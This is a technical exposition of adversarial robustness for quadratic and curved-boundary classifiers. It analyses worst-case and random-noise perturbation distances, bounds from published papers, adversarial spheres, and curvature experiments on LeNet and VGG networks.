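Suppose that $f(x)$ is positive. The attacker wants the nearest point $z$ with $f(z) = 0$. Problems with curved constraints like this one can have many local solutions, but a single quadratic constraint still allows an exact answer. Setting the derivative of $\|z-x\|_2^2 + \mu f(z)$ to zero gives $z_i = x_i/(1+\mu\lambda_i)$, which leaves only the number $\mu$ to find. It has to satisfy

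$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i x_i^2}{(1+\mu\lambda_i)^2} = 0.$$

The left side equals $f(x)$ at $\mu = 0$ and decreases as $\mu$ rises toward $1/|\lambda_{\min}|$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the most negative eigenvalue. It usually decreases without bound, so the equation has exactly one solution in this range, which bisection can find. For this $\mu$, the function $\|z-x\|_2^2 + \mu f(z)$ is convex and has its minimum at the corresponding boundary point. Since $f = 0$ everywhere on the boundary, the function equals the squared distance to $x$ there, so no other boundary point is closer.

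The one exception occurs when $x$ has no component along the axis of $\lambda_{\min}$ and the sum stays positive for every $\mu$ below $1/|\lambda_{\min}|$. The attacker then sets $\mu = 1/|\lambda_{\min}|$ and adds a component along that axis to bring $f$ to zero. The earlier example $f(x) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at the point (1, 0) is such a case. With $\mu = 1$, the first coordinate shrinks to ½ and the second becomes ½ or −½.

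When every eigenvalue is +1 or −1, let $P$ be the length of the part of $x$ in the coordinates with eigenvalue +1, and $N$ the length of the rest. Then $f(x) = P^2 - N^2$, and the worst-case distance is $\Delta = |P-N|/\sqrt{2}$.

### Why the maximum norm is harder

In the maximum norm, where each pixel may change by at most $\eta$, an attacker can choose each pixel's change separately for a linear classifier, because the sign of the pixel's weight determines the direction. With a quadratic classifier, the best change to pixel $i$ depends on the changes to every pixel $j$ for which $A_{ij}$ is not zero, and there are $2^n$ combinations of signs. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, point out that checking robustness at a single input is NP-hard in this norm, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every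 quadratic classifier unless P = NP.

They therefore let the attack exceed its limit somewhat. Their algorithm either finds a perturbation of maximum norm at most $C\eta\sqrt{\ln n}$ that changes the answer, for some constant $C$, or proves that no such perturbation of maximum norm at most $\eta$ exists. The user can make the algorithm's failure probability as small as desired.

The algorithm replaces the change $r_i$ to each pixel with a vector $u_i$ of length at most $\eta$, and each product $r_ir_j$ with the inner product of $u_i$ and $u_j$. This relaxation is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that computers solve efficiently. Its best value is at least as good for the attacker as the original problem's, because ordinary numbers are a special case of vectors. If even the relaxed attack cannot change the classifier's answer, no permitted perturbation can, and the input is certified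 as safe.

Otherwise the algorithm has to turn the vectors back into numbers, using a random Gaussian vector. On average this preserves the value that the relaxed attack reached. Each pixel's change then has a fixed part of at most $\eta$ and a normally distributed part with a standard deviation of at most $\eta$. The largest of $n$ such normal numbers is of order $\eta\sqrt{\ln n}$, which causes the overshoot. The factor $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is 2.6 for handwritten digits and 3.5 for ImageNet photographs.

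An algorithm with a much smaller overshoot seems unlikely. An algorithm that exceeded the limit by a factor of $\gamma$ would also approximate a well-studied combinatorial problem to within a factor of order $\gamma^2$, and the best known algorithm for that problem achieves only a factor of $\ln n$.

The same difficulty arises in training. If some linear classifier makes no errors under attack, Awasthi and colleagues can learn, in polynomial time, one that withstands attacks of the same size. For quadratic classifiers, their method guarantees robustness only to attacks smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$. They prove that some loss is unavoidable for efficient algorithms, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. They also remark that their learning theorem works for other norms whenever a suitable attack algorithm exists. The exact Euclidean solution is such an algorithm,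 so in the Euclidean norm there should be no loss beyond numerical error.

### An upper bound from second moments

For linear classifiers, the class means give an upper bound on the average worst-case distance. Fawzi and colleagues derive a similar bound for quadratic classifiers from the same lemma, which requires assumption (A), that is, a bound on the distance to the boundary in terms of $|f(x)|$. If $f(x)$ is positive, moving the input outward along the axis of $\lambda_{\min}$ by $\sqrt{f(x)/|\lambda_{\min}|}$ lowers $f$ by at least $f(x)$, so the boundary is at most that far away. Assumption (A) therefore holds with $\gamma = ½$, and $\tau$ is the larger of $|\lambda_{\min}|^{-1/2}$ and $\lambda_{\max}^{-1/2}$.

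The average of $f$ over a class depends only on the averages of the products $x_ix_j$. These form the second-moment matrices, $C_1$ for class +1 and $C_{-1}$ for class −1. They play the role that the means play for a linear classifier. Let $D = p_1C_1 - p_{-1}C_{-1}$, where $p_1$ and $p_{-1}$ are the shares of the two classes. A matrix version of Hölder's inequality limits the contribution of $D$ to $\|A\|\,\|D\|_*$. Here $\|A\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$, and the nuclear norm $\|D\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of $D$. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that neither of the extreme eigenvalues $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ is more than $K$ times the other in absolute value. The result is

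$$\rho_{\text{adv}} \le 2\sqrt{K\left(\|p_1C_1 - p_{-1}C_{-1}\|_* + 2M^2R\right)},$$

where $M$ is the greatest length of an input and $R$ is the risk.

Both versions of their paper bound $|x^\top Ax|$ by $\|A\|M$, but the correct bound is $\|A\|M^2$. The two bounds are equal in their experiments because every image has length 1.

The 2 in front of the root is the avoidable factor $4^{1-\gamma}$ from the lemma, and removing it halves the bound.

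### Line images with four pixels

The images of vertical and horizontal lines show what a quadratic classifier can gain. In the smallest version, each image has 2 by 2 pixels. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the left column from top to bottom, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ the right column. Fawzi and colleagues use the classifier

$$f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4,$$

which adds the products within columns and subtracts those within rows. It can also be written as $(x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$. An offset $a$ added to all the pixels cancels in both differences, so $f$ is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal line, whatever the brightness offset.

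This form makes the worst-case distance easy to find. The boundary consists of the images with $x_1 = x_4$ and those with $x_2 = x_3$. In each of the four images, both differences are 1 or −1. The smallest perturbation that brings one of them to zero changes its two pixels by ½ each and has length $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. For a line in the left column, the result can be an image with a bright corner, a dark corner opposite it and two equal gray pixels, which is no closer to a vertical line than to a horizontal one.

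With the offset $a = 0.1/\sqrt{n} = 0.05$, every error-free linear classifier has an average worst-case distance of at most 0.1. The quadratic classifier's average is seven times this bound and close to the upper limit for any error-free classifier. Each vertical image is 1.43 from each horizontal one, so no error-free classifier can have an average above 0.714.

The upper bound is much looser. The nuclear norm of $C_1 - C_{-1}$ is $2 + 8a$ and $K = 1$, so the theorem bounds the distance by 2.19, or by 1.10 without the avoidable factor.

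### Digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues trained several kinds of support vector machine on the two earlier tasks. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 gives a quadratic classifier, and one of degree 3 gives a cubic classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares the input with training examples by distance, and a smaller width makes the classifier more flexible. The table also includes the gap, which Fawzi and colleagues did not calculate.

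| Task and classifier | Test error | Worst-case distance | Random-noise radius | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s against 5s, linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| 4s against 5s, quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11.3 |
| 4s against 5s, cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10.5 |
| 4s against 5s, RBF, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | – | – |
| 4s against 5s, RBF, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | – | – |
| Airplanes against automobiles, linear | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
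| Airplanes against automobiles, quadratic | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Airplanes against automobiles, cubic | 15% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Airplanes against automobiles, RBF, width 1 | 16% | 0.04 | – | – |
| Airplanes against automobiles, RBF, width 0.1 | 13.1% | 0.06 | – | – |

The quadratic classifier is more accurate than the linear one on both digits and photographs. On digits it is also more than twice as robust to attacks, but on photographs it is no more robust. The printed values of 0.03 and 0.04 may be nearly equal before rounding.

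Fawzi and colleagues give quadratic bounds of 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, far above the measured 0.19 and 0.03. These are the lowest bounds the theorem can give, because they use $K = 1$, the smallest possible value, and leave out the risk. Including the 4.2% training error for the photographs raises their bound from 0.87 to 1.05.

A bound of 1.4 tells us nothing about images of length 1. Since $f(0) = 0$, the origin lies on the boundary, and no image can be farther from the boundary than its own length. If $K = 1$, a slightly better route shortens this to $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Halving the bounds gives 0.70 and 0.44, so even the improved bound for digits barely says more than this. (Support vector machines usually also add a constant to $f$, which the theorem does not cover.)

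In their preprint, Fawzi and colleagues write that the larger bound suggests "it is harder to find adversarial examples for more flexible classifiers". In the journal version, they claim only that robust classifiers may exist in flexible families, and add that the theorem does not imply that every quadratic classifier is more robust than every linear one.

The weaker wording is correct, because a higher upper bound on robustness doesn't make any classifier more robust. The line images prove that a quadratic classifier can be far more robust than any accurate linear one, and the digits provide a trained example. The photographs show that training doesn't always find such a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that better training could bring quadratic classifiers closer to their bound, but the bound is so loose that the gap between it and the classifiers' robustness is weak evidence for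 this.

### Three sizes of gap

Fawzi and colleagues prove no counterpart of the √n theorem for quadratic classifiers, and a short calculation shows why a single rule cannot hold. Let the noise be $\eta v$, where $v$ is a uniformly random unit vector. Then

$$f(x+\eta v) = f(x) + 2\eta\,x^\top A v + \eta^2\,v^\top A v.$$

The middle term behaves like the noise in a linear classifier with weights $2Ax$. It is nearly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $2\eta\|Ax\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. The last term, which doesn't appear in the linear case, has mean $\eta^2$ times the average eigenvalue of $A$ and standard deviation about $\eta^2\sqrt{2/n}$ times the standard deviation of the eigenvalues. It grows with the square of the noise length, so it matters most for inputs that need long noise to change their class.

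Suppose first that $A = \text{diag}(-1, \dots, -1, 1)$ and $x$ lies on the last axis. The worst-case distance is $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{2}$. In high dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the last axis, so nearly all of it adds to the negative terms of $f$, and $f(x+\eta v) \approx \|x\|_2^2 - \eta^2$. The classification changes once $\eta$ reaches about $\|x\|_2$. The gap therefore tends to $\sqrt{2}$ as $n$ grows, so random noise is almost as harmful as a worst-case perturbation.

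The effect of random noise is the opposite for inputs of the other class. If $x$ is perpendicular to the last axis, noise makes $f$ even more negative, so noise of any length has a negligible chance of changing the predicted class. The random-noise radius is then infinite, as it can be with an RBF kernel.

Now suppose that half the eigenvalues are +1 and half are −1, and that $x$ lies entirely in the positive part. The worst-case distance is again $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{2}$, but the average eigenvalue is now zero, so the noise no longer pushes $f$ one way. The last term has a standard deviation of about $\eta^2\sqrt{2/n}$ and has to overcome $f(x) = \|x\|_2^2$. This requires $\eta$ to be of order $n^{1/4}\|x\|_2$. For large $n$, the gap is approximately

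$$\left(\frac{2n}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)^2}\right)^{1/4}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is about 8, compared with 43 for a linear classifier.

The √n gap returns close to the boundary, where small noise can change the label and the squared term has little effect. For the balanced matrix, this happens when the worst-case distance is much smaller than $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. For the matrix with a single positive eigenvalue, the distance must be much smaller than $\|x\|_2/n$, because the squared term has a nonzero mean. The table gives the gap for $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, calculated with the normal approximation.

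| Worst-case distance as a share of $\|x\|_2$ | Half +1, half −1 | One +1, rest −1, input with $f > 0$ | One +1, rest −1, input with $f < 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 7.7 | 1.4 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 23 | 4.2 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 41 | 12 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 43 | 27 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 43 | 40 | 48 |

An average over both classes can therefore be infinite even when half of the inputs have a small gap, so for a quadratic classifier it is safer to report the random-noise radius separately for each class.

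The measured gaps are 11.3 for the digits and 24 for the photographs, close to the linear values of 12.0 and 23.8. A balanced matrix would give about 8 for the digits at the measured distance of 0.19, and about 22 for the photographs at 0.03. The result for the digits rules out a balanced matrix of this kind, but the result for the photographs is consistent with either value, because rounding allows any gap from 21 to 29.

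A plausible explanation is that the trained classifier has only a few large eigenvalues. For example, if $f(x) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and the other $n - 2$ pixels are unused, the boundary consists of two flat pieces, and noise rarely moves the input far toward either. At the point $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ the gap is $0.39\sqrt{n}$, which is 10.9 for digits. The gap approaches the linear value of 12.0 for inputs closer to one of the pieces. The measured 11.3 lies between these two values, but Fawzi and colleagues do not report the eigenvalues, so this explanation remains a guess.

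### Errors on concentric spheres

Fawzi and colleagues wrote down the robust quadratic classifier for the line images by hand. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied whether training finds such a classifier. Their data lie on two spheres centered at the origin in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. The classes are equally common, and inputs are uniformly distributed on each sphere. An input's length alone determines its class, so a sphere of radius 1.15 separates the classes perfectly and is 0.15 away from both.

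They trained what they call the quadratic network. It computes 1000 weighted sums of the input, squares each of them, adds the squares, multiplies the total by a constant and adds another constant. After a rotation of the input, this is equivalent to

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i^2 - 1,$$

and the boundary is an ellipsoid centered at the origin. Unlike the earlier quadratic classifiers, this one has a constant term, so the coefficients can all be positive. The network is right everywhere on both spheres exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. A larger coefficient causes errors on the inner sphere where it meets that axis, and a smaller one causes errors on the outer sphere.

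Training reached a perfect solution when it used a fresh random sample at every step, 50 million points in all. When it used a fixed set of a million points (100,000 according to a figure caption), 394 of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the permitted range. This second network still made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about $10^{-11}$.

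An error rate this low is possible because a typical input averages over all the coefficients. As before, we can draw a random point on the inner sphere by scaling a vector of independent standard normal numbers $g_i$ to length 1. The network errs on this point when $\sum_i(\alpha_i - 1)g_i^2$ is positive. For large $n$ this sum is approximately normal, so the error rate on the inner sphere is about

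$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)}{\sqrt{2\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)^2}}\right).$$

(The main text of the paper prints this formula with a wrong sign and without the square root, but the appendix has it right.)

Suppose that half of the 500 coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1. Every coefficient is then outside the permitted range, but their average, 0.8, is near the middle of it. The formula gives an error rate of about $10^{-18}$ on the inner sphere, and a similar calculation gives $10^{-19}$ on the outer one, so random testing would almost certainly find no errors. But an attacker can start at a typical inner point, increase the magnitudes of the coordinates with coefficient 1.1, and shrink the others to stay on the sphere. A move of about 0.36 is enough to produce an error, whereas two random inner points are typically 1.41 apart.

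An attack along the sphere does not change the input's length, so the true class stays the same. The altered input is also as likely under the data distribution as any other point on its sphere, so the common objection that adversarial examples fall outside the data distribution does not apply.

Gilmer and colleagues used the same kind of attack on a standard network with two hidden layers of 1000 units. The network was trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the average distance to the nearest error on the sphere was only 0.18. In the space between the spheres, the nearest point the network classified differently was 0.08 away on average, about half the ideal 0.15. The attack found no errors when the spheres had up to about 60 dimensions.

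The quadratic network made these errors even though it can represent a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues initialized it as one, with every coefficient in the permitted range, and continued training. The average loss kept falling, but after 1000 steps an attacker could find errors again. Confident answers on typical inputs lower the loss, and typical inputs hardly constrain any single coefficient.

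A network too small to classify perfectly can still have a very low error rate in the same way. One network had 1000 hidden units in 2000 dimensions, so it could respond to at most half of the directions, but its estimated error rates were $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that, for any classifier, the error rate on the inner sphere sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. Three very different trained networks, including the quadratic network and one with eight hidden layers, came close to this limit, so their boundaries were about as good as their error rates allowed.

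Robustness is possible on this data, however. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds features from the distances between training points and, with a modest amount of data, obtains a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack. It notes that a simpler use of distances, copying the label of the nearest training example, fails. In high dimensions, two points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is only 1.64 from one on the inner sphere, so this simpler classifier mislabels the outer sphere.

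The simplicity of an ellipsoid also helps an attacker who cannot see the network's weights. A symmetric matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ independent entries, or 125,250 for $n = 500$. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) concludes that on the order of $n^2$ queries are enough to attack the network. It also proves that the attacker needs at least on the order of $n$ queries, because the training data leave the orientation of the ellipsoid unpredictable.

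### Networks that learn a quadratic function

In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) calculate exactly how sensitive a quadratic network becomes when trained with unlimited data. They study regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a label. The inputs are standard normal, and the target is $x^\top Bx$ minus its average, where $B$ has no negative eigenvalues. They measure sensitivity by the mean squared length of the network's gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target. The test error is the mean squared error, divided by that of a network that always outputs zero.

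They consider a network that adds the squares of $k$ weighted sums. Training on an endless supply of examples leads it to the best approximation of $B$ by a matrix of rank $k$, which keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues and sets the others to zero. A quadratic function with matrix $A$ has the gradient $2Ax$, and its mean squared length is four times the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The sensitivity is therefore the share of $\sum_i\lambda_i(B)^2$ that the network has learned. The test error is the share that it has not learned, so

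$$\text{test error} + \text{sensitivity} \to 1.$$

If the network captures 90% of the sum, its test error is 10% and its sensitivity is 90% of the target's.

Dohmatob and Bietti call this a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The trade-off is mild because the network never becomes more sensitive than the function it has to learn. A network that always outputs zero has no sensitivity, just as a constant classifier is perfectly robust. This measure of sensitivity also differs from the worst-case distance, since multiplying $f$ by 10 makes the mean squared gradient 100 times larger but does not move the boundary.

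Another theorem covers "lazy" training, in which the weights stay so close to their random starting values that a linear approximation describes the change. The final function is the starting function plus a learned correction. According to the theorem, the starting function leaves the average test error unchanged but adds its own sensitivity to that of the trained network. The accompanying simulations also show higher sensitivity after a large random start.

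These two claims cannot both hold when the network has at least as many hidden units as inputs. In that case the test error tends to zero, so the learned matrix must approach $B$ and the sensitivity must approach the target's. The correction can cancel the starting function completely in this model, so extra sensitivity could remain only if training stops before it reaches the best solution.

With a finite training set, fitting the data exactly can itself force a quadratic function to be steep. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) considers a matrix $T$ of rank $k$ with $x_i^\top T x_i = y_i$ for $N$ generic training examples. With high probability, its largest absolute eigenvalue is at least

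$$c\,\frac{\sqrt{Nn}}{k}$$

for some constant $c$. Allowing a higher rank, which means more hidden units, lowers this minimum. At full rank it is $c\sqrt{N/n}$, so a quadratic function that fits many more examples than there are input dimensions must change rapidly in at least one direction.

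## Curved boundaries and when they still behave as flat

A linear classifier's boundary is flat everywhere. Quadratic classifiers have curved boundaries, and their gap can be either much smaller than √n or infinite. For other classifiers, the gap depends on how much the boundary bends over the distance that random noise moves the input along it. Near ordinary images, the boundaries of trained networks are almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few.

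### Measuring curvature with balls

*Robustness of classifiers* measures the curvature of a boundary as $1/R$, where $R$ is a radius (earlier formulas used $R$ for the risk). At each boundary point, consider the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and lies entirely in one class. $R$ is the smallest radius among all these balls.

A flat boundary has zero curvature because balls of any size fit against it. A sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$, and so do several such spheres if they are far enough apart. If two of them nearly touch, only small balls fit between them, so the curvature is high even though neither sphere bends more. Near a corner, the radius of the balls that fit shrinks to zero, so the curvature is infinite. The boundary of $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ consists of two straight lines that cross at the origin, so it has infinite curvature.

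### The curvature theorem

If the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation in a random subspace of dimension $m$ is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the worst-case distance $\Delta$. Most of this length runs parallel to the boundary. Over a distance $L$ along its tangent plane, a sphere of radius $R$ departs from the plane by about $L^2/(2R)$. With $L = \sqrt{n/m}\,\Delta$, the departure is small compared with $\Delta$ if $\Delta/R$ is much smaller than $2m/n$.

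Theorem 2 of *Robustness of classifiers* turns this estimate into a guarantee. Let $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ be the constants from the theorem for linear classifiers, which depend on $m$ and $\delta$ and approach 1 as $m$ grows. Define

$$c = \zeta_2\,\frac{\Delta}{R}\,\frac{n}{m}.$$

If $c \le 0.2$, then for two classes

$$(1 - 0.625\,c)\,\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta} \;\le\; (1 + 2.25\,c)\,\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

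with probability at least $1 - 4\delta$, where $\Delta_S$ is the length of the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace. Curvature therefore lowers the lower bound by at most 12.5% and raises the upper bound by at most 45%.

The proof uses the two balls of radius $R$ that touch the boundary at the point nearest to the input. The ball on the far side lies in the other class, so any perturbation that reaches it changes the answer, which gives the upper bound. The ball on the near side contains the input and lies in its class, so a perturbation that stays inside cannot change the answer, which gives the lower bound. In both cases, the proof uses trigonometry to compare the distance to the sphere with the distance to its tangent plane.

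For an ImageNet photograph and a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the condition requires $R$ to be at least 550 times the worst-case distance (with $\delta = 0.05$, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 80%). The condition is far stricter for a random line ($m = 1$). The constant $\zeta_2$ is about 1,090, and the radius must be at least 54 million times the worst-case distance for $n = 10{,}000$ and about 800 million times for ImageNet inputs.

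With more than two classes, the boundary has corners wherever three regions meet. The multi-class version of the theorem therefore treats the boundary between the input's class and each other class separately, and ignores any class so distant that a perturbation in the subspace should reach another class first. With 1,000 classes and a subspace with 1% of ImageNet's dimensions, the theorem guarantees a ratio between 8 and 16 with 90% probability if each relevant boundary has a radius at least 600 times its distance from the input.

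### Inside and outside a sphere

A spherical boundary shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose that $n = 10{,}000$ and $R = 100\Delta$, and the input lies inside the sphere. Let $u_1$ be the component of the random unit vector $u$ that points away from the center. Noise of length $\eta$ takes the input out of the sphere when

$$(R-\Delta)^2 + 2(R-\Delta)\,\eta\,u_1 + \eta^2 \ge R^2.$$

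The term $\eta^2$ makes it easier for noise in any direction to cross the boundary. Even noise that starts out parallel to the nearest part of the boundary ($u_1 = 0$) leaves the sphere at a length of about $\sqrt{2R\Delta} \approx 14\Delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the random-noise radius is $12\Delta$, compared with $43\Delta$ for a flat boundary. Noise of length $10\Delta$ changes the answer less than once in a million trials, while noise of length $17\Delta$ does so more than 99% of the time.

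If the input lies outside the sphere, the same term moves it away from the boundary. A line from the input can hit the sphere only if its direction has a component of at least 0.14 toward the center. The typical component is 0.01, and only a fraction of about $2 \times 10^{-45}$ of all directions reach 0.14. Random noise of any length therefore practically never reaches the sphere, so the random-noise radius is infinite.

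The table gives the gap for $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| $R/\Delta$ | Input inside the sphere | Input outside the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | infinite |
| 100 | 12 | infinite |
| 1,000 | 27 | infinite |
| 10,000 | 40 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 42.6 | 43.4 |
| Flat boundary | 43.0 | 43.0 |

The gap from outside becomes finite once $R$ exceeds about $3{,}700\Delta$, and at $100{,}000\Delta$ the sphere is practically flat. The noise radius for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ depends only on the 1% of directions that lead most directly to the boundary. The theorem requires a much larger ratio $R/\Delta$, 54 million, partly because it also covers lines that run nearly parallel to the boundary, and many of these miss the sphere when they start outside it. For 90% of random lines to hit the sphere at all, $R$ must be at least 1.3 million times $\Delta$. The remaining factor of about 40 comes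 from loose constants.

Gilmer and colleagues studied concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. With the ideal boundary at radius 1.15 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gap is 3.2 on the inner sphere and infinite on the outer one, compared with 9.6 for a linear classifier in the same dimension.

### Subspace attacks on LeNet and VGG

*Robustness of classifiers* tested the $\sqrt{n/m}$ rule on four trained networks, which were two LeNets (small convolutional networks), one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 for ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, the experimenters drew a random subspace and searched for the shortest perturbation inside it. They divided its length by the worst-case distance and multiplied by $\sqrt{m/n}$, so an exact match with the rule gives 1.

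The average was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and every subspace size, from the whole space down to 1% of its dimensions. The table shows the averages and standard deviations for two of these sizes. The last column gives the corresponding values for two classes with a flat boundary, calculated from the distribution of $\|P_S w\|_2$.

| Network | $m/n = 1/16$ | $m/n = 1/100$ | Flat boundary, $m/n = 1/100$ |
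|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

For digits, the smallest subspace has only about 8 dimensions, and chance alone explains the large spread. The average is lower than for two classes, perhaps because an attacker can choose the easiest of nine other classes. For photographs, the average is 4% to 8% above the flat value and the spread is wider, so their boundaries are close to flat but not exactly so. Both lengths come from a numerical search and may be overestimates, so the ratio could be too high or too low.

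The experiment supports the rule for attacks in subspaces but does not test random noise, the case $m = 1$. The smallest subspace measured for ImageNet has about 1,500 dimensions. Random noise appears only in an illustration, where adding clearly visible noise makes VGG-F classify a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke. The perturbation from an attack in a random 10-dimensional subspace is much harder to see.

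In another demonstration, the permitted perturbations are combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. These patterns span a subspace with about 1/228 of the dimensions, so the rule predicts a perturbation 15 times as long as the shortest one. Although the subspace is not random in the theorem's sense, the resulting perturbation changes the network's classification and is still invisible in the photograph.

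Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard conclude from the close match that the networks' boundaries have limited curvature. That conclusion needs more evidence, because under the theorem low curvature implies a match, but a match does not imply low curvature. For example, the boundary of $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ has infinite curvature, yet its gap is still of order √n. Fawzi et al. did not measure $1/R$, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the shortest perturbation and a random direction. The curves in these slices were nearly straight except where two classes' boundaries met. For one set of slices, the curvature was low enough to satisfy the theorem's condition at $m = n/1000$.

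Strong curvature can easily go undetected in a random slice. At a smooth point, the boundary has $n-1$ perpendicular directions whose curvatures are called the principal curvatures. The curvature of a slice along a random direction is a weighted average of these. If 100 of about 10,000 directions curve around the input with a radius of $100\Delta$ and the rest are flat, a typical slice has a radius of about $10{,}000\Delta$, which hides the strong curvature.

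Random noise averages over the principal curvatures in the same way. The gap in this example is about 40, the same as for a sphere of radius $10{,}000\Delta$, rather than 12. The slices are therefore weak evidence about the curvature in the theorem, but much better evidence about the effect of random noise.

### A boundary between two parallel planes

Many networks are built from piecewise linear functions, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. Because every crease has infinite curvature when measured with balls, the theorem does not strictly apply. Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with one that allows creases.

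The definition of local approximate flatness uses two planes parallel to the boundary's tangent plane at the point nearest to the input. These planes lie at distances $(1-\gamma)\Delta$ and $(1+\gamma)\Delta$ from the input. A classifier is locally approximately flat if, within some distance $T$ of the input, every point before the first plane has the input's label and every point beyond the second has a different one. The boundary can have any shape between the two planes. If it has no tangent plane at the nearest point, any plane through that point can be used instead.

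Noise never changes the answer if it stops before the first plane, and always does if it passes the second. The bounds for linear classifiers therefore still hold, with the lower one multiplied by $1-\gamma$ and the upper one by $1+\gamma$. In other norms, the gradient of $f$ at the nearest boundary point replaces the weights $w$. For $n = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the Euclidean gap lies between about 39 and 47.

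The distance $T$ must be at least the length of the noise, here about $47\Delta$. A spherical boundary stays between the two planes over this distance only if its radius is at least about $11{,}000\Delta$. This is far less than the 54 million that the curvature theorem requires for a random line, partly because the noise radius depends only on the most harmful 1% of directions. The model is also better suited to creases and to boundaries with a few strongly curved directions because, as Franceschi and colleagues note, their results still hold if the condition is satisfied only with high probability.

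They tested the predictions on VGG-19, using 200 ImageNet photographs and uniform noise in a range of $\ell_p$ norms. The formula has one constant, which they had fitted to a linear classifier of handwritten digits and did not adjust for VGG-19. In the Euclidean norm, the formula predicts that to change 1.5% of the answers, noise must be about 198 times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes an answer. They report that the formula was accurate for every norm they tried. The subspace experiments did not include this test of random noise, which is demanding because the constant was left unchanged.

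A second test applied the formula for the maximum norm to the rounding of pixel values. If an attacker can fool the network by changing each value by a tenth of a brightness level (out of 255), the formula predicts that the network tolerates rounding to steps of about 32 levels, which leaves 8 shades per color. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 photographs. Most images kept their label with 3 bits per value, which is 8 shades, even though the pictures looked coarse.

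The formula was less accurate for noise that affects only nearly white pixels. For typical boundary directions, it predicts a gap between $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$ and $2\sqrt{n}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.15$. Across 30,000 photographs, the gap mostly stayed within this range but could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues point out that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise and the boundary are not independent. If plain backgrounds have little effect on the network's output, less of the noise than usual points toward the boundary, which would explain the larger gap.

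### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) later measured the principal curvatures directly in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. They used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and NiN, and computed the curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. The large majority were close to zero. A small number were clearly nonzero, and most of these were negative.

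Positive curvature here means the boundary wraps around the image, like a sphere seen from inside, and negative curvature means it bends away. Boundaries that bend away on average make random noise slightly less effective than flat ones do. This could be why the subspace ratios for photographs were a few percent above the flat value, though nobody has tested this explanation.

The strongly curved directions were similar across images. Fawzi and colleagues collected them from 100 training images and extracted the 200 most common. Near new images, the boundary also curved much more along the leading directions than along random ones. Noise confined to these 200 directions changed LeNet's classifications far more often than noise of the same length in the remaining 2,872.

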